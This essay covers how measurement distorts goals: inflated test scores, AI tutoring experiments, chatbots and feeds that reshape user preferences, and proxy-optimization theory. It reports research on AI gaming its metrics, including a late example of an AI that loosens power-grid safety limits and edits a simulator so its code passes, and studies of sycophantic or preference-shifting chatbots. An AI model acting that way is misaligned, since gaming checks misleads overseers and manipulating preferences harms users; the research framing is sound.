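Neal (2013) points out in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that if this year's test questions were all new and untried, a higher average score could mean either better pupils or easier questions. To compare years, test designers therefore reuse some questions or try new ones out beforehand. In many systems, a fifth or more of the questions come from the previous year's test, and even the new ones tend to follow old formats that designers know will work.

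### How scores rise faster than understanding

Score inflation is a rise in scores much larger than the improvement in learning behind it. The simplest cause is that teachers narrow what they teach. Koretz shows a list from a high school in Quincy, Massachusetts, that matches each section of an algebra chapter with past test questions on it. Five of the seven sections have no questions, so a teacher who is short of time can see what to skip. The economist Brian Jacob found in *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (2005) that after Chicago attached consequences to reading and mathematics scores in 1996, teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies.

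Teachers can also coach pupils on patterns that recur in a particular test. One preparation book told pupils that the sides of right-angled triangles are often in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. A pupil who memorizes these can find many missing sides without understanding Pythagoras's theorem, but will be stuck if the two short sides are 4 and 5. In another of Koretz's examples, a review sheet asked how much each of b band members must raise if the total is $12,000. The real test asked how much each of n cheerleaders must pay towards $420.

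An American accountancy exam gives unusually clear evidence of coaching. Neal reports that the pass rate on its regulation paper rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010. In 2011 the examiners changed the computer format without significantly changing the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. It partly recovered the next year, perhaps because preparation companies had worked out the new format. Accounting courses are very unlikely to have improved and then worsened quickly enough to explain these changes.

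Where officials count how many pupils pass, schools also have a reason to focus on pupils near the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 60 and a pupil's score varies by luck with a standard deviation of 5 points. Extra lessons worth 4 points raise the chance of passing from 34% to 66% for a pupil who would otherwise average 58. For a pupil who would otherwise average 40, the chance stays below 0.1% even with the lessons.

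Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, looked for this pattern among fifth graders in Chicago. The No Child Left Behind Act, an American law of 2001, threatened schools with sanctions if too few pupils reached a set standard. They compared the scores of the first fifth graders tested under the law with scores predicted from their third-grade results, using the previous group of pupils to estimate the prediction. They divided the pupils into ten groups by their earlier scores. The sixth group from the bottom gained the most, just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and more than 0.13 in mathematics. The bottom two groups, whose chance of reaching the standard in either subject was below 10%, gained nothing, and the weakest pupils did slightly worse than expected in mathematics.

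An earlier Chicago reform had a second, much lower threshold for sixth graders, who had to attend summer school if they missed it. Under that reform, the weakest pupils did no worse than expected, and gains tended to be larger at every level. This supports the idea that the position of the threshold matters. It also means a higher standard can leave more children without extra help. Neal and Schanzenbach did not test whether the gains in the middle reflected real learning, so some of those may be inflated too.

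Some teachers cheat. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell the next, and in which many pupils gave the same suspicious run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, rejects the whole idea that high stakes cause teaching to the test, which then inflates scores. According to the article, a doctor named John Cannell discovered in the 1980s that every American state using nationally standardized tests claimed to be above average, and he blamed cheating by educators. Cheating doesn't easily explain why accountancy candidates did worse when the format changed, though. If it were the whole explanation, locking up test papers and using outside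 invigilators would solve the problem.

### Checking a test against one that nobody drills for

If pupils have learned to read better, they should also do better on another reading test. American researchers usually make this comparison with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a sample of pupils, gives no results for individual schools, and has little effect on anyone's career.

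RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether large gains on Kentucky's state test were real. Between 1992 and 1994, average fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations on the state test, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the 1992 scores to about the 78th, but fell by 0.03 on the national assessment. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), reports that Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

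Kentucky built its test around its own standards for what pupils should learn, as Koretz explains in Education Week (2008). Scores can become inflated even on a test that covers the right things, if teachers neglect other things that matter.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) made a similar comparison in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, after gains on the state test had become known as the "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national assessment they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. The gap between black and white pupils shrank quickly on the state test but widened slightly on the national assessment.

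Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on a different mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. Averaging scores by school normally strengthens such a correlation, but here it fell to 0.02. If some schools had drilled much harder than others, their averages would reflect drilling as well as mathematics, and ranking schools by those averages would be a poor way to compare how much their pupils knew. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from them.

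Jacob found the same divergence in Chicago. Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities, but younger pupils did no better on a state exam that carried few consequences.

Two tests of the same subject never cover quite the same material, so some difference between their scores is not a sign of inflation. This matters less in a case Koretz presents, where a district replaced its test with a similar one. Scores dropped by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. Researchers then gave pupils the old test, and their scores were about half a year lower than those of earlier pupils who had prepared for it. The district's pupils had apparently become better at the new test and worse at the old one.

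The national assessment works as a check largely because schools have no reason to prepare for it. If an education ministry began paying bonuses for results on it, the ministry would need a different check.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom's model

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explained why paying people for what can be measured may be worse than not rewarding performance at all. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If time spent on one task leaves less for the others, rewarding one means the worker gives up more by spending an hour on another.

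Take a teacher with 20 hours a week, who spends m hours on skills in the test and u hours on everything else. Pupils learn √m from the first and √u from the second, so the first hours on either achieve the most. The teacher cares equally about both kinds of learning, and also receives a bonus worth b for each unit of tested learning. The teacher's payoff is:

(1 + b) × √m + √u

It is highest when m/u = (1 + b)².

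| Bonus b | Hours on tested skills | Hours on the rest | Tested learning | Other learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The measured result improves each time the bonus goes up, while the total gets worse. The test in this example measures tested learning perfectly, so a more accurate test would not help. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be the best contract even for someone who would respond eagerly to a bonus. They also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. That may work in a factory, but a teacher often has to teach both fractions and persistence in the same lesson.

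The loss depends on the teacher's hours staying fixed at 20. If a bonus of 1 led the teacher to work 23 hours, the extra effort would outweigh the distortion. A bonus can also help if the tasks support each other, as when practice in reading makes science easier to learn.

### Gains that were real

There is evidence that accountability has produced extra effort and some real learning. Columbia Business School describes a study of No Child Left Behind that used differences between states' standards, under which a school that just passed in one state would have failed in another. Pressure from the law made untenured teachers in the tested grades work longer hours than their peers. It had neutral or positive effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their scores in low-stakes tests of reading, mathematics and science.

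The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) reviewed 15 incentive programs, using results from low-stakes tests where possible. Programs that put pressure on whole schools had some of the larger effects, about 0.08 standard deviations, mostly in elementary mathematics. An effect of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. High-school exit exams lowered the graduation rate by about two percentage points without raising achievement.

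Texas fits this picture, since its fourth graders improved much more in mathematics on the national assessment than the country did. Koretz, a severe critic of these policies, accepts in Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* that they deserve part of the credit for younger pupils' progress in mathematics, but he judges that the harm was greater. That judgment is partly about values, because it requires weighing better arithmetic against lost history lessons. But nobody could have reached it from the high-stakes scores alone, because those scores showed much larger gains.

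### When AI does the practice

AI can inflate a pupil's practice work much as coaching inflates a test score. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. After a mathematics lesson, pupils practised with only their notes and textbook, with a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor version of it instructed to give hints and withhold answers. Then everyone took an exam without AI.

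| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both versions a great success. Even the pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. The tutor version avoided the harm, but its pupils did no better in the exam.

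Later experiments suggest that how people use AI matters at least as much as how capable it is. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a later quiz taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Within the assisted group, those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

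A more encouraging trial tested Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. When a pupil made a mistake in mathematics, the AI drafted a message and a human tutor checked it before sending it. These pupils solved a new problem from the next topic 66% of the time, compared with 61% for pupils tutored only by humans. The trial was small and the tutors could correct the AI, so it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that a child uses alone at home.

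All three experiments could separate help from learning because the researchers set a later task without the help. Companies that sell AI tutors can do the same, but it costs them more than counting correct answers on the screen. A further problem is that a tutor trained to raise scores on a known exam may find predictable patterns in the exam faster than any preparation company, and teach those.

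### Questions that nobody can rehearse

As the right-hand column of the skills table suggests, one remedy is to draw new questions from the whole subject every year. Neal describes a proposal by the economist Eric Hanushek for a bank of questions so large and varied that teaching to the test would amount to teaching well. Neal doubts that size alone is enough, because if designers write the questions to strict specifications, coaches will work those out from past tests. He would encourage very different formats and forbid trying out the questions beforehand.

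The drawback is that officials could no longer compare one year with the next, so Neal proposes two separate systems. Officials would use an ordinary low-stakes test to track achievement over time, and an unpredictable one to judge teachers by how their pupils rank against others who started at a similar level. The first test is still necessary because rankings can't show whether everyone improved.

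AI makes the unpredictable test much cheaper, since it can write thousands of questions and give each pupil a different set. If each of 25 pupils is tested on 40 of the 400 skills, chosen at random, the class as a whole will be tested on about 93% of them. The random selection would move one pupil's score by about 7.5 percentage points but the class average by only about 1.5. Such a test therefore gives only a rough measure of one pupil but a much better measure of the class. The national assessment already gives different pupils different questions for this reason.

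AI might also estimate how hard a question is before any pupil has seen it, which would make scores comparable across years again. An error in those estimates would look just like a change in what pupils know, so an agency would need to check them against the answers of real pupils who have nothing at stake. Coaches can also use AI, to generate as many imitations of last year's paper as they like. A pupil who can answer all the imitations has learned the subject if the exam questions range over all of it, but may have learned only the question formats if the exam comes from one model that reuses a few of them.

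An oral exam tests more directly whether pupils can use what they know in unfamiliar cases. When a pupil says that a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a long side of 5, the examiner can change the 3 to a 5, or ask what happens if the angle is not quite a right angle. Few schools can afford enough human examiners to test every pupil this way.

At New York University in late 2025, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos had a voice AI examine 36 students on their own projects and cases from the course. The exams lasted about 25 minutes each and cost about $15 in total. Three language models graded the transcripts separately, then revised their grades after seeing each other's. In a survey afterwards, 70% of students agreed that the exam tested their understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam, and only 13% preferred it.

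Students' opinions are weak evidence of validity, and agreement among three models may reflect shared tendencies. A better test would have experienced teachers examine some of the same students without seeing the AI's grades, then give all the students an unfamiliar problem a few months later. This would also show whether the AI had mistaken confidence or fluent English for understanding. The exams would need supervision, since a student at home could get answers from another AI.

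An oral exam that could cover any topic in mathematics would still test only mathematics. The National Research Council notes that academic tests do not directly measure performance in untested subjects, or qualities such as curiosity and persistence. A head teacher whose job depended on the oral exam results would still have a reason to replace a music lesson with more mathematics.

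## Autonomy when the system being judged shapes preferences

A chatbot, or a recommender (software that chooses which posts or videos people see), can change what its users want. This changes what their satisfaction scores mean, just as drilling pupils for a test changes what their test scores mean. Companies usually judge these systems by clicks, ratings and return visits. If a system has led people to want what it offers, those figures will be high whether or not it has made anyone's life better.

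The good at risk is autonomy, or governing oneself. Everyone's wants come partly from parents, friends and advertisements, so philosophers have to explain which influences leave people in charge of their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction undermine autonomy, but no agreement on why.

### Three accounts of autonomy

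Ines, an invented example, is a widow who used to sing in a choir and see her friends most evenings. A year ago she installed a companion chatbot, and she now spends every evening with it. She has thought about this calmly and is glad of it. The chatbot won her over by agreeing with everything she said. She hasn't noticed this and would be dismayed to learn it. The choir still meets nearby and would welcome her back.

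On one account, people are autonomous when they endorse their own motives on reflection. Ines does, so she is autonomous. A drug addict who doesn't object to being addicted is autonomous too, and strict defenders of this account accept that result.

A second account concerns how people acquired their preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, John Christman holds that people act autonomously on a desire only if they would not reject it after reflecting on how they acquired it. Ines would reject hers, so she is not autonomous. This explains why indoctrination is a threat even to contented people, though thorough indoctrination might also shape how they reflect.

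On a third account, which the philosopher Joseph Raz defended in the 1980s, a person is autonomous only if she has an adequate range of worthwhile options. Ines has that range as long as the choir meets. If it disbanded and her friends moved away, she would no longer be autonomous on this account, although her feelings and their history would be unchanged.

Some philosophers add that people need enough self-trust to form their own views, and that others can destroy that self-trust. A chatbot that kept telling Ines she was a poor judge of people might destroy hers.

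Measuring autonomy therefore requires different evidence for each account. An interview with Ines would show what she endorses, but we would need a record of her conversations to see how she came to endorse it.

### The fox and the grapes

A lack of options can also change what people want. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach the grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form unintentionally because they can't have the alternative. If only satisfied wants count, the fox is no worse off. Elster distinguished this from learning. The fox would probably want the grapes again if it could reach them, but someone who has tried both town and country and prefers the town won't change their mind when a country home becomes available.

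Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used such cases to argue against judging lives by satisfaction. Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, in which nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier, and thought they had learned to expect less. Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water but didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government program reached them. Both concluded that governments should judge wellbeing by people's capabilities instead.

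One objection is that this is paternalistic, since whoever decides whose contentment to discount may simply dislike how others live. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences that people endorse on reflection. Someone who loses the use of their legs and comes to love chess has adapted to a smaller set of options, but it would be insulting to tell them that their enjoyment doesn't count.

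Sen and Nussbaum can partly answer this, because a new well adds an option without forcing anyone to drink from it. Their answer is harder to apply to a recommender, which has to put something at the top of the feed, and what it puts there may affect what people later want.

### What a satisfaction score mixes together

Suppose Ines rates three ways of spending her evenings from 0 to 10. The last column shows the ratings she would give if she knew how the chatbot had won her over and remembered both kinds of evening clearly.

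| Evenings | Before the chatbot | After a year with it | If fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends only | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Some of each | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Chatbot only | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Before the chatbot, Ines spent her evenings with friends and rated them 8. Now she spends them with the chatbot and rates them 9, so her satisfaction has risen by 1 point. That rise has two parts:

change in satisfaction = (new life − old life, both by her old preferences) + (new life by her new preferences − new life by her old ones)

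1 = (3 − 8) + (9 − 3) = −5 + 6

The first part is the change in her life by a fixed standard, and the second is the change in the standard. One can also split the rise using her new preferences as the fixed standard. Her life has then improved by 5 points (from 4 to 9), while her rating of her old life has fallen by 4 (from 8 to 4). The same 1-point rise can therefore be a loss of 5 by her old preferences and a gain of 5 by her new ones.

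Satisfaction is evidence about an outcome only if the standard people judge it by stays fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the system. Here the chatbot affected both the outcome and the standard. Surveying more widows or assigning access to the chatbot by lottery would not separate the two effects. A lottery would only make the estimate of the 1-point rise more accurate.

Ines's old preferences favour friends only, her new ones favour the chatbot only, and her informed ones favour some of each. None of these is a safe standard in general. If we judged by earlier preferences, we would count it as a loss when a man who hated exercise comes to love it, and if we judged by later ones, we would approve of any indoctrination that worked. Informed preferences sound best, but nobody can interview a fully informed Ines, so somebody has to decide what she would know and guess what she would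 say.

### The choice of judge in mathematical form

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this choice. At each step t, an AI takes an action aₜ, and a person with preferences θₜ gives it a rating R. The action may also change the person's preferences for the next step. Leaving out changes in the outside world, three ways of scoring the AI are:

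by preferences at each moment: Σ R(aₜ, θₜ)

by initial preferences: Σ R(aₜ, θ₀)

by final preferences: Σ R(aₜ, θ_final)

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps, the AI scores +100 by his preferences at each moment, −300 by his initial preferences and +300 by his final ones. An AI that maximizes the first score will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people who can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back. If converted people give higher ratings on average, such an AI will convert them if it plans far enough ahead.

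Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait attracts users' clicks immediately and erodes their trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing the judge and found a flaw in each.

| Whose preferences judge the AI | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| The person's final ones | Rewards any influence that succeeds |
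| The person's initial ones | Can trap people in views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on those |
| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person's at the next moment only | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
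| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must favour the AI over no AI or be neutral | Often permits only doing nothing |

Satisfying a person's initial preferences can even cause them to lose those preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. The last rule in the table, which is the most cautious, would leave Ines with her friends because both alternatives are worse by her old preferences.

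Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders come closest to the first rule, since clicks reflect what a user wants at that moment. Standard chatbot training resembles the second rule because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that succeeds in flattering them therefore gets a good rating.

The difficulty remains even though the model assumes that everyone's preferences, and the way they change, are known exactly, which is good evidence that the difficulty is inherent. Carroll and colleagues also note that the numbers don't distinguish good influence from bad. If the AI showed Bob running routes instead of conspiracy theories, his ratings could be identical, but most people would be pleased for him.

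Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*. They want developers to govern how AI changes preferences over time, and to ensure that people endorse the changes on reflection and are not manipulated into them. They also distinguish passing wants from goals, identities and values, which is useful because a feed may change what someone wants tonight without changing their values. But requiring reflective endorsement raises the same problem as the case of Ines, who endorses her evenings with the chatbot.

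### What people click and what they endorse

People's choices in a feed differ from what they say they want, but by less than critics of social media might expect. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) showed 806 Twitter users the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm had picked for them and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Users wanted to see tweets like the algorithm's slightly more than tweets like the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations.

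Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted made the feed less angry. But it mostly removed attacks on the user's own side, and left the number of attacks on the other side about the same. A feed that users endorse may therefore be more pleasant for them without being better for public debate.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment with 6,488 people, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, that recommendations based on what people ideally wanted got somewhat fewer clicks than those based on their actual preferences, but people felt better off and thought their time was better spent. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, and 29% preferred the baseline. Interviews have limits, since *Human bias in algorithm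 design* (2023) points out that people often can't explain their own preferences.

These experiments compare two kinds of preference at one time, so they can't show whether a feed changes either. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes by randomly assigning 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching the other way had no comparable effect.

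A likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The two groups of users had chosen their original feeds, so they may also have differed in how easily they change their minds. Still, the result is a reason for caution about studies that ask people to quit and then look for a change. An earlier experiment seemed reassuring because it switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram and found no effect on political attitudes.

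### Influence in conversations with AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made an open AI model warmer or colder by altering its internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chat briefly with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But the warm versions made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener on future AI companionship. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

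Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About 25% would show that pattern if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), also found little effect on wellbeing. Its 183 participants either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games. After 21 days, the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or social health, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But three or four weeks may be too short to see the effects of a year like Ines's.

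People can rate flattery highly even when it makes them behave worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with an AI that took their side became less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the AI's answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that the user would come to hold false beliefs, or hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

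In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received higher approval than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message it had drafted and feeling that "it wasn't me". But when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, ratings were above average. Users seem to have lowered their ratings only for harm they noticed, as one would expect if the AI had changed the beliefs they were judging it by.

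These figures are rough. The classifier came within one level of human raters in over 95% of cases, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues saw single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone over time, and they don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Heavy dependence appears to be rare but not negligible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users. Some of them may resemble Ines, since *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who report both less loneliness and more problematic use.

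### Measures that do not rely on satisfaction alone

One remedy is to ask people again later, ideally after some time away from the system. This catches enthusiasm that wears off, as it did with the warm chatbots, but assumes that the system's influence also wears off, which it may not. X users kept following the activists, and most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs still held them. An AI interviewer could ask far more people far more often, but Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people what they want also helps form their answer.

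A comparison group that has never used the system can show how far the system has moved people's preferences, if researchers assign people at random and the system doesn't reach the comparison group through their friends. Kirk and colleagues also had a group of 1,506 people who chatted with the AI only once, but didn't assign them at random. Even a perfect comparison can't show whether the change was good. Asking the comparison group to judge that assumes people can evaluate an experience they haven't had, and someone who has never learned to read may not see the point of books.

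Ease of leaving is simpler to measure. A regulator could time how long it takes to close an account, or pay users to stop for a month and count how many go back. High usage means little if leaving is hard, and even if leaving is easy, it is good evidence only if people's reasons for staying are their own. Ines could delete her chatbot in ten seconds but doesn't want to. Many of the students who wanted the whole campus off TikTok could have left at any time, but didn't want to be the only ones to leave.

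One advantage of measuring the variety of people's options is that a company can't improve it just by pleasing its users more. A researcher could check whether Ines still has friends who would answer her calls, and whether she gets her news from more than one source. Someone has to decide which options count, since 50 chatbots with the same manner offer little more choice than one. It is also better to count the options people could take than the ones they do take, because otherwise someone who is happy living alone would be counted as harmed. But this measure misses any influence that leaves the options in place.

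A trial could combine all four. Suppose a city offers companion chatbots to lonely widows by lottery, pauses the chatbots for a month after six months of use, and then asks the widows whether they want them back. If they do, and their friendships are as strong as those of the widows who lost the lottery, the city has fairly good evidence that the chatbots did no harm. If they do but their friendships have weakened, the city still has to choose whose preferences should count.

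It could ask each widow at the start which changes she would welcome, but that would give her earlier preferences authority over her later ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If she had also told it at the start how she could change her mind, for example by repeating the request a day later, the assistant could follow her first instruction without binding her to it permanently.

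## How far optimization drifts when some goods go unmeasured

A city that judged its companion chatbots only by how satisfied widows were could weaken the widows' friendships without meaning to, because the target leaves friendship out. How much the widows lost would depend on what the chatbots had to do to raise the satisfaction scores and on how much friendship the widows had to begin with.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem mathematically. In the model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited. The person gives an AI a proxy that counts only some of those features, and the AI raises the proxy as far as it can. In one example, a company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' interactions, the variety of its content and the wellbeing of its community. Wellbeing is extremely hard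 to measure, so the company includes only revenue and interaction quality in the proxy.

### Why omitted goods fall to their lowest level

In the model, once the AI has raised the proxy as far as possible, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose the variety of content were still above its minimum. The AI could cut it slightly and use the user attention this freed to earn more revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

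The proof assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources, which often isn't true of social goods. A shop that maximizes sales needs its customers' trust, so it will protect that trust even if nobody measures it, but it has much less reason to protect trust that benefits only other shops.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the result also applies when the measured features have no value of their own. For example, a university department that counts publications may flood journals with variations of the same paper, although nobody wants a high count for its own sake.

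A proxy can also fail by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for reaching an intermediate stage can lead a system to stay there. For example, a charity that paid staff bonuses based on its bank balance might never spend the money.

### A worked example

Neth's example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Total value is x + y, neither good can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that:

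2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Suppose officials divide 20 units of resources between happiness and beauty. Raising happiness to level x takes 2ˣ units and raising beauty to level y takes 2ʸ, so each one-point increase in either good doubles the resources it needs. The total, x + y, is highest when each good gets 10 units, which puts both at 3.32 and the total at 6.64. If officials can measure only happiness and push it as high as possible, beauty falls to 0, which still uses 1 unit because 2⁰ = 1. The other 19 units raise happiness to 4.25, so the total is also 4.25.

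Whether this is an improvement depends on the starting point. If both goods start at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. A crude target may therefore help a society with little of either good, but one with plenty of the unmeasured good has much more to lose.

The next table shows what happens at the limit of the resources, where more happiness always means less beauty.

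| Happiness | Beauty | Total | Beauty lost per extra unit of happiness at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 1 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 11 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | None left to lose |

Officials who start with happiness and beauty both at 3 have some resources to spare. They can raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which increases the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, they have to give up beauty to raise happiness further, and by the time happiness reaches 4, the total has fallen back to 6.

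The total then falls faster. Raising happiness from 3.32 to 4 lowers the total by 0.64, but raising happiness from 4 to 4.2 lowers the total by another 1.10. A late warning therefore allows much more loss, because most of the loss comes from the last small gains in the measured good.

### When the end is worse than the beginning

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which the total eventually falls below any given level. The condition is roughly that a change taken far enough in any direction must become either impossible or very bad. Neth objects that the result also requires sufficiently low floors. In the example, the change from 2 of each is a gain because of the floor under beauty. The condition also excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm even with such a limit.

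Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted good is above its floor today and every possible world with that good at its floor is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then make the world worse than it is now. The condition holds when both goods start at 3, because the best world without beauty is worth only 4.25. It fails when they start at 2.

Actual Balance requires people to say which of two worlds is better, but not by how much. This makes it easier to apply to contested goods. People who disagree about the value of trust may still agree that their country would be worse off without any.

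The result concerns only the long run, not how fast an AI approaches the maximum or by what route. A government that changes its targets every few years may never come close. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained simulated agents on imperfect proxies in many small artificial worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, performance on the true goal rose and then fell as the agents optimized harder. These proxies mixed the true goal with an unrelated one, so 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often omitting a good does harm.

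Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI can safely maximize a fixed goal defined by outcomes only if the goal contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In one of their examples, a utility company tells an AI to reduce power cuts and pass regular simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every trick in advance.

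Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. This is unrealistic, since anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that another will be. The researchers argue that the conclusion still holds if the AI can generalize between similar outcomes, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. They also prove that a limited amount of optimization can improve on the starting point, as it does in Neth's example, but the proof doesn't show how to find that amount.

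### Measuring more, or changing what is measured

Adding measures reduces the loss. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the company's four goods count equally, and their squares can sum to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the results are as follows.

| Goods in the proxy | Total value when the proxy is at its maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

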